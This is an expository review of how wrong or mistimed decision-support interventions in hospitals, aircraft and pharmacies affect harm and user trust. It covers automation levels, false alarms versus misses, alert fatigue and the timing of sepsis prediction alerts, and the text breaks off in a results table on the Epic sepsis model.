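# Safeguards against wrong and mistimed AI interventions in safety-critical decision support, and their effect on user trust

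## What counts as a bad intervention, and what trust means here

Decision support systems are computer programs that help a person judge a situation or choose what to do. In hospitals, they flag dangerous drug combinations and suggest treatments. In aircraft and cars, they warn of a collision, and some brake or steer to avoid one. Many newer systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data instead of a programmer writing them. The mistakes these systems make are hard to foresee.

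Such mistakes matter most in safety-critical industries. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) defines these as industries where a failure can kill or injure people, harm the environment or damage property. The review covers studies published between 2011 and April 2023 that tested an AI system with its intended users in one of these industries. Of 481 search results, 13 qualified, eight of them from healthcare. The most common arrangement was assisted decision-making, in which the system influences the decision but a person makes it.

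An intervention is anything the assistant does that affects the user's decision, whether a warning, a recommendation or an action of its own. An intervention can be bad in its content or its timing. A suboptimal action is an intervention whose content is worse than an available alternative, including doing nothing. A mistimed intervention comes before it is warranted, too late to help, or when it disrupts the user's work. A safeguard is any design feature or procedure that prevents, blocks or delays a bad intervention, or limits its damage.

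### Three roles of an assistant

An assistant can inform, recommend or act. These three roles simplify the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The paper separates four functions that a machine can take over from a person: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An assistant that informs gathers and analyses information. One that recommends also proposes an action, and one that acts carries it out.

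Aviation has its own versions of the scale. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), distinguishes four levels of AI. A Level 0 system processes information with no link to a decision, and a Level 1 system supports a person who decides. A Level 2 system takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may run with little or no human intervention in real time. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes the same range by the person's role. A person "in the loop" approves every action, a person "on the loop" supervises while the system acts, and when the person is "out of the loop" the system acts alone.

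The same error does more harm as the assistant's authority grows. A hypothetical case involves a blood utilization calculator, one of the products in the review by Bach and colleagues. It recommends how many units of red blood cells an adult patient needs to reach a target level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Suppose a nurse draws a sample from a line that also carries a saline drip. The saline dilutes the blood, so the laboratory reports a haemoglobin of 6.1 grams per decilitre when the true value is 9.1.

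If the assistant only informs, it marks the value as low. The doctor sees a patient with good colour and a steady pulse, doubts the number and orders a repeat test, which takes a few minutes. If the assistant recommends, it tells the doctor to "give two units", and the doctor has to question the plan as well as the number. If the assistant acts, it orders the blood and starts the transfusion, and the patient risks a reaction or fluid overload for no benefit. Suppose doctors catch the error nine times in ten when they see only the value, six times in ten when they see the recommendation, and never when the system acts by itself. A thousand diluted samples would then lead to 100, 400 and 1,000 needless transfusions, respectively.

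The cockpit case is real, although it involved conventional software rather than AI. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reported on it in *In-flight upset* (2011). On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them spurious. At this stage, the fault had only taken up the pilots' attention.

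Two minutes later the flight control computers acted on the same unit's false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When one sensor differed from the other two, the computers' filter used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds, but spikes 1.2 seconds apart got past it. The computers pushed the nose down for less than two seconds, which threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. Of the 315 people on board, at least 119 suffered injuries, 12 of them serious.

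The same fault appeared on two other flights, and neither aircraft pitched down. Authority therefore made the harm possible, but the harm also depended on an unlucky pattern in the data. Authority also has benefits. According to NASA slides on automation, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when the automation works and greater problems when it fails.

The less time a user has, the less a recommendation differs from an action. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), such software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that health professionals can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on it. According to the law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026),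 the FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions may fail this condition, but has not settled which decisions are time-critical. According to *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a commentary on the legal site JD Supra, the agency's reason is that automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion, can lead clinicians to over-rely on software, especially when time is short. A doctor with ten seconds to accept or refuse a recommendation has little more than formal control. EASA similarly warns that placing a human in the loop "is not enough".

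### Four outcomes of a warning

A warning system either issues a warning or doesn't, and a warning is either needed or not, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts below are for a hypothetical hospital ward system that monitors 1,000 patients, 20 of whom later deteriorate.

| | Warning needed (20 patients) | No warning needed (980 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| System warns | Correct warning: 16 | False alarm: 49 |
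| System stays silent | Miss: 4 | Correct silence: 931 |

The system warns about 80 per cent of the patients in trouble and gives no warning for 95 per cent of the others. Yet a nurse on this ward hears 65 warnings, and 49 of them, about three in four, are false alarms. The nurse doesn't notice the 931 times the system correctly gave no warning, although these are most of its correct decisions.

The same four outcomes apply to recommendations and automatic actions, but they cover only whether the assistant should have intervened. An assistant can be right to intervene and still recommend a suboptimal action, for instance when it correctly warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure but proposes the wrong drug.

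### The time window

Timing belongs to the idea of decision support from the start. The FDA guidance cites a description of it as information for clinicians and patients "presented at appropriate times". Every intervention has a window. It opens when the evidence first warrants the intervention and closes when the intervention can no longer help. The closing time usually falls well before the harm itself, because people need time to respond:

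closing time = time of harm − time needed to respond

Suppose a patient is bleeding slowly after surgery, and at 14:00 their haemoglobin falls below 7, the hospital's threshold for transfusion. Without blood, heart damage will begin at 15:30. Matching, fetching and starting the blood takes 50 minutes, so the window for advising a transfusion runs from 14:00 to 14:40. In each of the following cases, the advice is "transfuse two units".

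The advice to transfuse is too early at 13:15, when haemoglobin is 8.4 and the bleeding may still stop by itself. The patient could receive blood unnecessarily. At the time, the user cannot tell early advice from a false alarm, and may treat it as one even if the patient later needs the blood. Designers of automatic systems sometimes guard against early intervention. Hobbs and Li describe a ground collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft that takes over only after a human pilot would have pulled up.

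Advice given at 15:00 is too late because the harm occurs at 15:30 and the blood cannot arrive before 15:50. An evaluation based only on whether the alert came before the event would still count it as a success.

Advice given at 14:10 falls inside the window but is disruptive if the doctor is placing a breathing tube. An alarm could make the doctor's hand slip, or the doctor could dismiss it and forget it. Waiting ten minutes would avoid the problem and leave 20 minutes to spare. Unlike the other two failures, this one depends almost entirely on what the user is doing rather than on the patient's state, so a system that monitors only the patient has no way to avoid it.

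Timing also changes the count on the ward. If four of the 16 correct warnings come after the window has closed and two come before it opens, only ten of the 20 patients receive a correct warning within the window. The success rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent, although the content of the warnings is the same.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers have used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, and the act of taking it. Much of the work on automation has adopted the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust between people and in machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust therefore applies only when the outcome is uncertain and the user has something to lose.

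Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the user follows the system, checks it, ignores it or switches it off. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about the system lead to trust, which is an attitude, then to an intention to rely, and then to behaviour. Workload, the user's confidence in their own skill and the effort of engaging the system, among other factors, also affect what the user does, so defining trust as behaviour would mix its effect with theirs. The paper *Trust Us* links the attitude to the intention by proposing that people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive, which determines their willingness to rely.

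People can therefore rely on a system without trusting it. Suppose a doctor on a night shift has learned that seven out of ten infusion pump alarms are false. An alarm now indicates that a pump is delivering a drug ten times too fast. Checking would take five minutes, and a real overdose would do lasting harm in two. The doctor puts the loss from ignoring a true alarm at 100 and the loss from a needless stop at 1. Ignoring the alarm then carries an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, and obeying it 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The doctor stops the pump but still does not trust the alarm, and a log of obeyed alarms would not show that distrust.

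Experiments also suggest that people can rely on a system more than they trust it. Lee and See cite work by Bliss and colleagues in which people complied more with more urgent warnings, even when the rate of false alarms was high. Operators can also trust an automatic system and mean to use it but lack the time to engage it. An evaluation that measures only trust or only reliance can miss either case.

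### Why more trust is not the goal

Trust is calibrated when it matches how dependable the system is in the situation at hand. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and undertrust (which Lee and See call "distrust") falls short of it. Their review describes overtrust on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The review also describes undertrust in some paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

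Trust needs to match an assistant's ability in the situation at hand because that ability can differ greatly from its average. Suppose that an assistant gives correct advice for 95 per cent of adults and 60 per cent of children, and that nine patients in ten are adults. Its overall accuracy is 91.5 per cent. A doctor who trusts it to that degree for every patient is well calibrated on average but badly overtrusts it for every child. The doctor's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which requires trust to follow differences between the system's functions and changes in its ability from one moment or context to the next.

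In a study of 223 dermatologists, poor calibration limited the benefit of AI advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked them to classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, then decide again with advice from an AI, some of it deliberately wrong. In 1,384 decisions the doctors should have switched to the AI's answer, but they did so in only 139 (10 per cent). In 569 they should have kept their own answer, and they did so in 487 (86 per cent). The advice therefore corrected 139 decisions and spoiled 82, a net gain of 57 out of about 5,350, which is consistent with the study's reported improvement in accuracy of about one per cent.

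These doctors lost far more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, so encouraging them to rely on the assistant more might well have helped. But the researchers had set how often the advice was wrong, and the same encouragement would do harm with an assistant that was wrong more often. Being better able to tell good advice from bad would help doctors with any assistant.

Trust also depends on things unrelated to whether advice is correct. Lee and See report that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. A designer can therefore raise trust without fixing any errors. Lee and See advise designing for "appropriate trust not greater trust", and add that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better than a more capable one that its users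 cannot understand.

Every safeguard should therefore be judged on whether it reduces harm and whether it moves trust towards what the system deserves. Hobbs and Li note that people can use a system safely without trusting it, and can trust it in a use that is unsafe, so a safeguard may do one without the other. A hard limit that blocks tenfold overdoses protects patients, but doctors who never see the blocked orders may come to trust the assistant more than its advice merits. An apology after an error may win back users' trust even if the assistant will repeat the error.

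## How errors and ill-timed interventions erode trust

A designer who must choose between one kind of error and another needs to know how each affects trust, as well as how much direct harm it does. Users should trust an assistant less when it makes mistakes, but low trust can also do harm. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compares users' trust ratings with what they did when an AI disagreed with them. People who reported low trust more often ignored correct advice (the correlation ranged from −0.74 to −0.90 across task settings), and people who reported high trust more often followed wrong advice (0.50 to 0.78). These correlations come from averages at each level of trust, so they overstate how well trust predicts any single decision. Even so, an error that shifts a user's trust is likely to affect how they treat later advice, including correct advice.

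### The cost of an error in a pharmacy

Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, measured this loss of trust decision by decision. In a simulation of a routine safety check, 50 licensed US pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference image of the prescribed drug, then accepted or rejected the bottle. An image-recognition system made the same comparison.

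Each pharmacist did 100 checks in each of three conditions, and the order of the conditions varied. In one, the AI gave advice from the start of each check, showing whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line of the pills matched. In another, it gave advice only after the pharmacist had decided and only if it disagreed, asking the pharmacist to confirm or change the response. In the third, the pharmacists worked without the AI.

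After each AI-assisted check, the pharmacists learned whether they and the AI had been right, then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed how trust changed from one rating to the next. The AI normally identifies 98.5 per cent of pills correctly, so each pharmacist would have seen only one or two errors per 100 checks. To produce more errors, the researchers added images that the AI had misread, which lowered its accuracy to 79 per cent. In each block of 100 checks, the AI wrongly rejected 16 correctly filled bottles (false alarms) and wrongly accepted five bottles that held the wrong drug (misses).

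Trust changed most when the AI intervened to disagree, by an average of 15.8 points up or down, compared with 6.1 points when it gave advice beforehand and 2.8 when it silently agreed. Much of this difference could come from how often the AI was wrong in each situation, rather than from the interruption itself. Suppose that pharmacists working alone are right 95 per cent of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would then disagree with the AI in about 24 of every 100 checks, and the AI would be wrong in 20 of those. In the other 76, both would be wrong only about once. Across the study, trust changed by an average of 15.80 points after an AI error and 2.98 after a correct output. Combining these averages with the error rates predicts changes of 13.7 points on disagreement, 5.7 with advice beforehand and 3.2 on silent agreement. These predictions are close to the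 actual results, even though they assume that timing has no effect.

It is fairer to compare the same error across conditions. When the AI wrongly rejected a correctly filled bottle, trust fell by 18.1 points if the AI was challenging a pharmacist who had rightly accepted it, by 16.0 if the pharmacist had seen the bad advice from the start, and by 10.8 if the pharmacist had also wrongly rejected the bottle and the AI had silently agreed. The last estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 5.6 to 16.0). Kim and colleagues suggest that a false challenge to a correct decision is conspicuous, whereas the pharmacist shares the blame for a joint mistake. They found no significant difference between the conditions for misses or for correct outputs.

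The wrong challenge therefore lowered trust by about two points more than the same error in advice shown first, which lowered it by 16 points. On these figures, preventing errors would protect trust far more than changing when the advice appears.

The losses of trust may differ in a working pharmacy. An AI that is right 98.5 per cent of the time errs so rarely that each error may be more surprising. In the study, the AI interrupted the pharmacists whenever it contradicted them, so the researchers can't tell whether the interruption or the contradiction reduced trust. They treat the comparison between disagreement and silent agreement as exploratory, because the pharmacists' decisions determined which one occurred. They analysed only the pharmacists' self-reported trust, not whether it changed their later decisions.

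### Three regularities of trust over time

Kim and colleagues also found that the pharmacists' trust followed three patterns seen in earlier experiments, most of which used simple tasks and non-expert participants. Trust carried over from one moment to the next, failures affected it more than successes did, and it changed less with experience.

Each trust rating closely tracked the one before it, and the correlation weakened as the gap between ratings grew. An error can therefore still affect trust when the next piece of advice arrives. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, found a similar effect in behaviour. In their experiments, 1,511 people predicted whether speed-dating couples would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing an AI's. People who adopted the AI's advice and then learned that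 their own first guess had been better relied on it significantly less in later predictions. They often moved their answers away from its advice, which made their predictions worse.

Trust changed by an average of 15.80 points after an error, compared with 2.98 after a correct output. Lee and Moray reported this pattern as early as 1992. When people ran their simulated pasteurisation plant, trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply after each of two faults. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) showed that the imbalance persists when errors are common. In a memory test, 75 adults used an automated aid that suggested which of two pictures they had seen before and was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Trust rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale after correct suggestions and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 after wrong ones.

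Users in that experiment also judged the aid partly by outcomes. A wrong suggestion lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led someone to abandon a correct answer, but by only 3.7 when the person kept the correct answer, even though the aid had made the same mistake. If clinicians react similarly, a dangerous recommendation that a colleague happens to catch will lower their trust less than an equally faulty one that harms a patient. A correct suggestion raised trust more when the user's first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2).

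The pharmacists reacted less as they gained experience. Each further error moved trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before, and each further correct output by about 0.04 points less. At that rate, the twenty-first error moves trust eight points less than the first. A pharmacist who has given up on the system will also stop changing the rating, and a rating close to zero can hardly fall further, so smaller changes do not mean that trust has settled at the right level.

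### How many successes offset one error

The pharmacists' average changes allow a rough estimate of how accurate an assistant must be to keep its users' trust. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are correct. Trust neither rises nor falls overall when the gains equal the losses:

*p* × 2.98 = (1 − *p*) × 15.80

*p* = 15.80 ÷ (2.98 + 15.80) ≈ 0.84

About five correct outputs offset one error (15.80 ÷ 2.98 ≈ 5.3), so the break-even accuracy is about 84 per cent. An assistant that is right less often than that loses trust over time.

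The calculation is only an illustration, because its predictions for a full block of 100 checks are unrealistic. At 79 per cent accuracy, the correct outputs would add 235 points and the errors would remove 332, a net loss of 97 on a 100-point scale. At the AI's normal accuracy of 98.5 per cent, trust would rise by 270 points, which is impossible. Real changes shrink with experience and stop at the ends of the scale. The two averages also measure the size of each change but not its direction. Trust fell after some correct outputs, and the calculation counts those falls as gains, so the true break-even point is probably higher.

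The break-even accuracy also depends on the task. The same arithmetic with Yang and colleagues' figures gives about 72 to 76 per cent. This is broadly consistent with their participants' trust after the last trial, which averaged 57 points with an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, 74 at 80 per cent and 82 at 90 per cent.

The ratio is more useful than the threshold. Suppose a designer could add a new type of advice that is right four times in five. For every five pieces of advice, the assistant would gain about 12 points of trust and lose about 16, so users would trust it less even though most of the new advice is correct. Abstention, which means deliberately giving no advice on a case, can avoid such a loss. But break-even accuracy indicates only whether trust will grow, not whether the system deserves it, because an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time could steadily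 gain trust while its errors killed patients.

### False alarms and misses

The break-even calculation treats all errors alike, but users respond differently to false alarms and misses. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish two responses to an alerting system. Compliance is the tendency to do what an alert calls for. Reliance, in their narrower sense, is the tendency to take no action while the system is silent. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, because users learn that an alert may mean nothing. Misses mainly weaken reliance, because users can no longer assume that all is well when the system is silent.

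Safety systems tend to produce far more false alarms than misses. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Most alarms are therefore false, and operators respond more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley separated the effects of false alarms and misses in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no help, another had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that were right in only 48 of 80 trials. In the other 32 trials, one of these alarms gave false alarms and the other missed failures.

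Students whose alarm sometimes missed failures still reacted to genuine alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the group with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). But they no longer assumed that silence meant nothing was wrong, and kept checking the gauge themselves. As a result, they caught about 95 per cent of the failures that the alarm missed, but they kept the target in place less well than the perfect-alarm group.

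Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine alarm, compared with 0.91 seconds for students who had no alarm, probably because they checked the gauge before they acted. They also did worse on the joystick task while the alarm was silent, even though this alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge. False alarms therefore damaged students' responses to both the alarm and its silence, while misses damaged only one of these. With about eight students per group and alarms that were wrong 40 per cent of the time, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size in practice.

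Dixon and colleagues suspected that false alarms did more damage partly because they are easier to notice. A user can recognise a false alarm immediately but may never learn of a miss. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 people who monitored drones with the help of a collision warning system. When the two kinds of error were made equally noticeable, trust fell by similar amounts. As expected, people still complied more with the miss-prone system's warnings and relied more on the false-alarm-prone system's silence.

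This result supports the idea, discussed by Chancey and Handley in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, that people hold two separate kinds of trust, one in a system's signals and one in its silence. A questionnaire only about general trust could produce the same score for two systems that fail in opposite ways. An evaluator would learn more by measuring how quickly users respond to a real warning and how often they check for themselves when there is no warning.

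Which error reduces trust more also depends on its consequences. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) questions whether the usual finding, that false alarms reduce trust more than misses, would hold on a railway. A false alarm there may only cause a delay, while a miss could mean that the train hits someone. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* describes an earlier experiment in which pharmacists did the same pill-checking task with an AI that was right 82 per cent of the time. They lost more trust when the AI approved the wrong drug (a miss) than when it rejected the right one (a false alarm).

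The difference was significant only among pharmacists who also saw a chart of how certain the AI was. The researchers think the chart made the misses more damaging to trust by showing high certainty, so that the pharmacists saw the AI as confidently wrong. Each pharmacist encountered only two misses, compared with 16 false alarms, so this finding rests on few events. Showing the AI's certainty is a popular remedy, but its effects here were mixed, since the chart raised trust at the end of the experiment but deepened the loss of trust after a confident error.

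Systems can also make both errors at once, for example by overlooking a fault and highlighting a healthy part nearby. The train researchers cite work by Müller and colleagues in which the combined error did more harm than the two separate errors added together. A designer who estimates the harm from each error separately may therefore underestimate the total.

### Interventions at the wrong moment

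The evidence on timing is less direct. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that an early warning can become a false alarm if the threat then disappears. A late warning may tell users something they already know. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites a simulator study by Abe and Richardson in which drivers had little trust in a system that warned them after they had begun to brake.

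Song and Wolfe's experiments suggest that drivers tolerate small timing errors better than false alarms. In the first, 46 drivers watched short dashcam clips and indicated which side of the road a hazard appeared on. Some clips included a series of beeps that started between half a second before the hazard and a tenth of a second after it. The beeps sped up responses at every timing, by about 400 milliseconds for the earliest beeps, but they also reduced accuracy by about three percentage points.

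In the second experiment, half of the clips had no hazard and some of the beeps were false alarms. A different group of 48 drivers spotted hazards no faster with the beeps than without them, even when the warning system was right in 80 per cent of the clips. How often a hazard appeared also changed from the first experiment, so either that or the false alarms could explain the result. The drivers also found most hazards without help, which left little room for improvement. Song and Wolfe measured behaviour, not trust, and tested timing errors of half a second at most.

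In a hospital, an alert can appear a step too early in the workflow. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify the medicines a patient was taking before admission. Pharmacists and physicians share this task, and the alert fires if a physician opens the process before the pharmacist has finished. The content of the reminder is correct, but the physician cannot usefully act on it yet.

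Alerts that appear as soon as a clinician opens a patient's record cause a similar problem. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically said that they dismissed these alerts quickly. One explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal", and said that updating the patient's resuscitation status was not a priority at that moment. This clinician objected to the alert's timing but did not say it was wrong, so designers cannot tell from such a dismissal whether the user would have trusted the alert at a better time.

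### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to alerts after seeing too many. It is most familiar from hospital software that warns about medication. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians' override rates for such alerts can exceed 90 per cent, and overriding can become a habit that leads them to miss the alerts that matter. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, of which 30 reported mostly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Some staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

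Nurses may dismiss an alert because they have lost trust in the system and conclude that the alert is probably wrong, or because they have stopped paying attention and do not consider whether it is right. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes this loss of attention as a shift from deliberate thinking to mental shortcuts, so that clinicians evaluate each alert less deeply as the number of alerts grows. More accurate alerts would give nurses who have lost trust a reason to trust the system again, but would do little for those who have stopped paying attention unless the number of alerts also fell.

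An evaluator could distinguish lost attention from lost trust by changing the number of alerts while keeping the share of false ones constant. Suppose nurses on one ward receive five alerts per shift, four of them false, and nurses on another receive 25 alerts, 20 of them false. An alert is equally likely to be true on both wards. If the nurses on the second ward respond to a smaller share of the true alerts, the cause is probably lost attention rather than lost trust in the system.

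The same review describes a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues that comes close to making this comparison. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than ten. However, the study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and compared the nurses at a single point in time. Wards with more alerts may also have had sicker patients, busier staff or a higher share of false alarms.

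Clinicians who distrust alerts are not always fatigued by them. Some clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported less fatigue from poor-quality alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A survey that measured only fatigue would have made those alerts look like less of a problem, even though they gave the clinicians almost no help.

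Override rates are a poor measure of how often alerts are wrong or ill-timed. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists several good reasons for an override, including a duplicate message, a known exception and a justified clinical decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, users overrode an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease 742 times out of 1,243 (59.6 per cent). In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's record or discuss the matter with the patient.

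Those are sensible responses to a single high reading, and many of these users may have taken the warning seriously. Others may have picked the first plausible reason to close the window. To find out, an evaluator would have to check whether users who promised to repeat the measurement did so.

### When frequent errors did not erode trust

The experiments with pharmacists and memory tests suggest that users should soon lose trust in an assistant that is wrong half the time, but a study of clinicians found a less consistent pattern. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians judged AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. The researchers deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. The participants accepted or rejected each recommendation,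 rated their trust from 1 to 7, and then learned whether the recommendation was correct.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two series of cases. Average trust in series A fell from 5.04 on the first case to 3.21 on the last. In series B it went from 4.80 to 4.32, and there was no downward trend in a statistical model that adjusted for factors such as case difficulty. The AI's overall accuracy was about 48 per cent in both series.

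The difference has several possible explanations, and the study's design cannot separate them. The two series contained different patients, and the wrong recommendations came at different points after the eighth case. Participants in series B had 45 seconds for each case, while those in series A had no time limit. The order of errors may also matter by itself. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people a classifier that made at most one false alarm in 14 images. Their paper, *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, reports that trust depended on when the error occurred and how severe it was, as well as on accuracy. They warn that a designer could inflate trust by arranging for a session to end well.

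Another difference is that the pharmacists rated the AI itself after learning whether it had been right, while the clinicians rated each recommendation before learning this. The clinicians answered questions about how much they trusted the recommendation, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. In both series, the fifth case was the first with a wrong recommendation. Average trust in series A dropped from 5.38 to 3.56 on that case, although nobody had yet told the participants that the AI was wrong, so they must have been responding to the case or the recommendation itself. Trust in series B may therefore have held up because the later recommendations looked more plausible, and not because the participants forgave the earlier errors. Some trust did carry over, since people who rated one recommendation highly tended to rate the next one highly too.

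Lower trust did not reliably protect the participants from bad advice. On average they rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones, yet they accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They did not accept 112 of the 680 correct ones (16 per cent), although 26 of these were series B cases with no recorded decision. By contrast, the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study mostly relied on their own judgement rather than the AI's advice.

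Choudhury and colleagues describe their work as a pilot study and draw no conclusions about real patients. Most of the participants were nurses, who do not usually make such diagnoses alone. ChatGPT drafted the cases, and one physician reviewed them. Still, a fall in trust in this study would have looked like an appropriate response to a bad assistant, even though the participants kept accepting half of its wrong advice.

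## Testing whether advice is right and arrives in time

Designers cannot count on users to filter out an assistant's errors. Before choosing a safeguard, they need to know how often the advice is wrong and how often it is right but too late, because a remedy for one can worsen the other. For example, raising the score that triggers an alert reduces false alarms but delays correct alerts, because a patient who is getting worse takes longer to reach it.

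Much of the evidence on how to test for wrong or mistimed advice comes from work on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Early antibiotics and fluids are associated with lower mortality, but the first signs are vague, so many hospitals run software that scans patients' records and warns staff when the risk of sepsis is high.

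### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between an alert and the event it predicts. If an alert appears at 10:00 and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 14:00, the lead time is four hours. But if the doctor had already suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics at 09:30, the alert came half an hour after the doctor acted. A lead time therefore means little unless the evaluator states which event it is measured against.

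Evaluators usually calculate median lead time only from the patients the system flagged, which leaves out the missed cases. If a system flags 60 of 100 patients with sepsis, with a median lead time of two hours, only about 30 of the 100 get at least two hours' warning. About 30 get less, and 40 get none.

Two common measures of accuracy leave out timing altogether. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the condition. Take a hypothetical hospital with 100 sepsis patients, where the system flags 80 of them at some point in their stay, but 60 of those only after treatment has begun. Useful sensitivity counts only the patients flagged before then:

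sensitivity = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%

useful sensitivity = (80 − 60) ÷ 100 = 20%

Suppose the system also flags 240 patients who never develop sepsis. Its positive predictive value is then 80 ÷ 320, or 25 per cent, but only 20 of the 320 flagged patients, about 6 per cent, have sepsis that nobody is treating yet.

### Leakage from clinicians' own actions

A model can reach a high sensitivity in this way because the patient's record reflects doctors' suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, which looks for bacteria, and a test for lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. The doctor may also start antibiotics. In the training records, patients with these orders often turned out to have sepsis, so each new order raises the patient's score. An alert appears when the score crosses the threshold. If the patient later meets the formal criteria, an evaluator counts the alert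 as a correct prediction.

Kamran and colleagues call this problem label leakage. In 3,193 of 3,766 hospital stays with sepsis (85 per cent), they found at least one such order before the patient met the formal criteria. Antibiotic orders came a median of 55 minutes before the criteria were met, blood culture orders 46 minutes and lactate test orders 43 minutes. A model could therefore "predict" many of these cases about three-quarters of an hour ahead just by detecting the orders.

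### The first Epic sepsis model

The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the US hospital records software company Epic Systems. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and its inputs included antibiotics.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a commercial sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. At the alert threshold, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent). Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check an average of 38 flagged stays to find each patient whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

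Epic had reported better results than the validation found. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the validation's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis and its timing differently, using billing codes. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a hospital stay, but not the hour it began.

Kamran and colleagues then tested the timing directly, using 77,582 stays at the same centre between 2018 and 2020. They evaluated the model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

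| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
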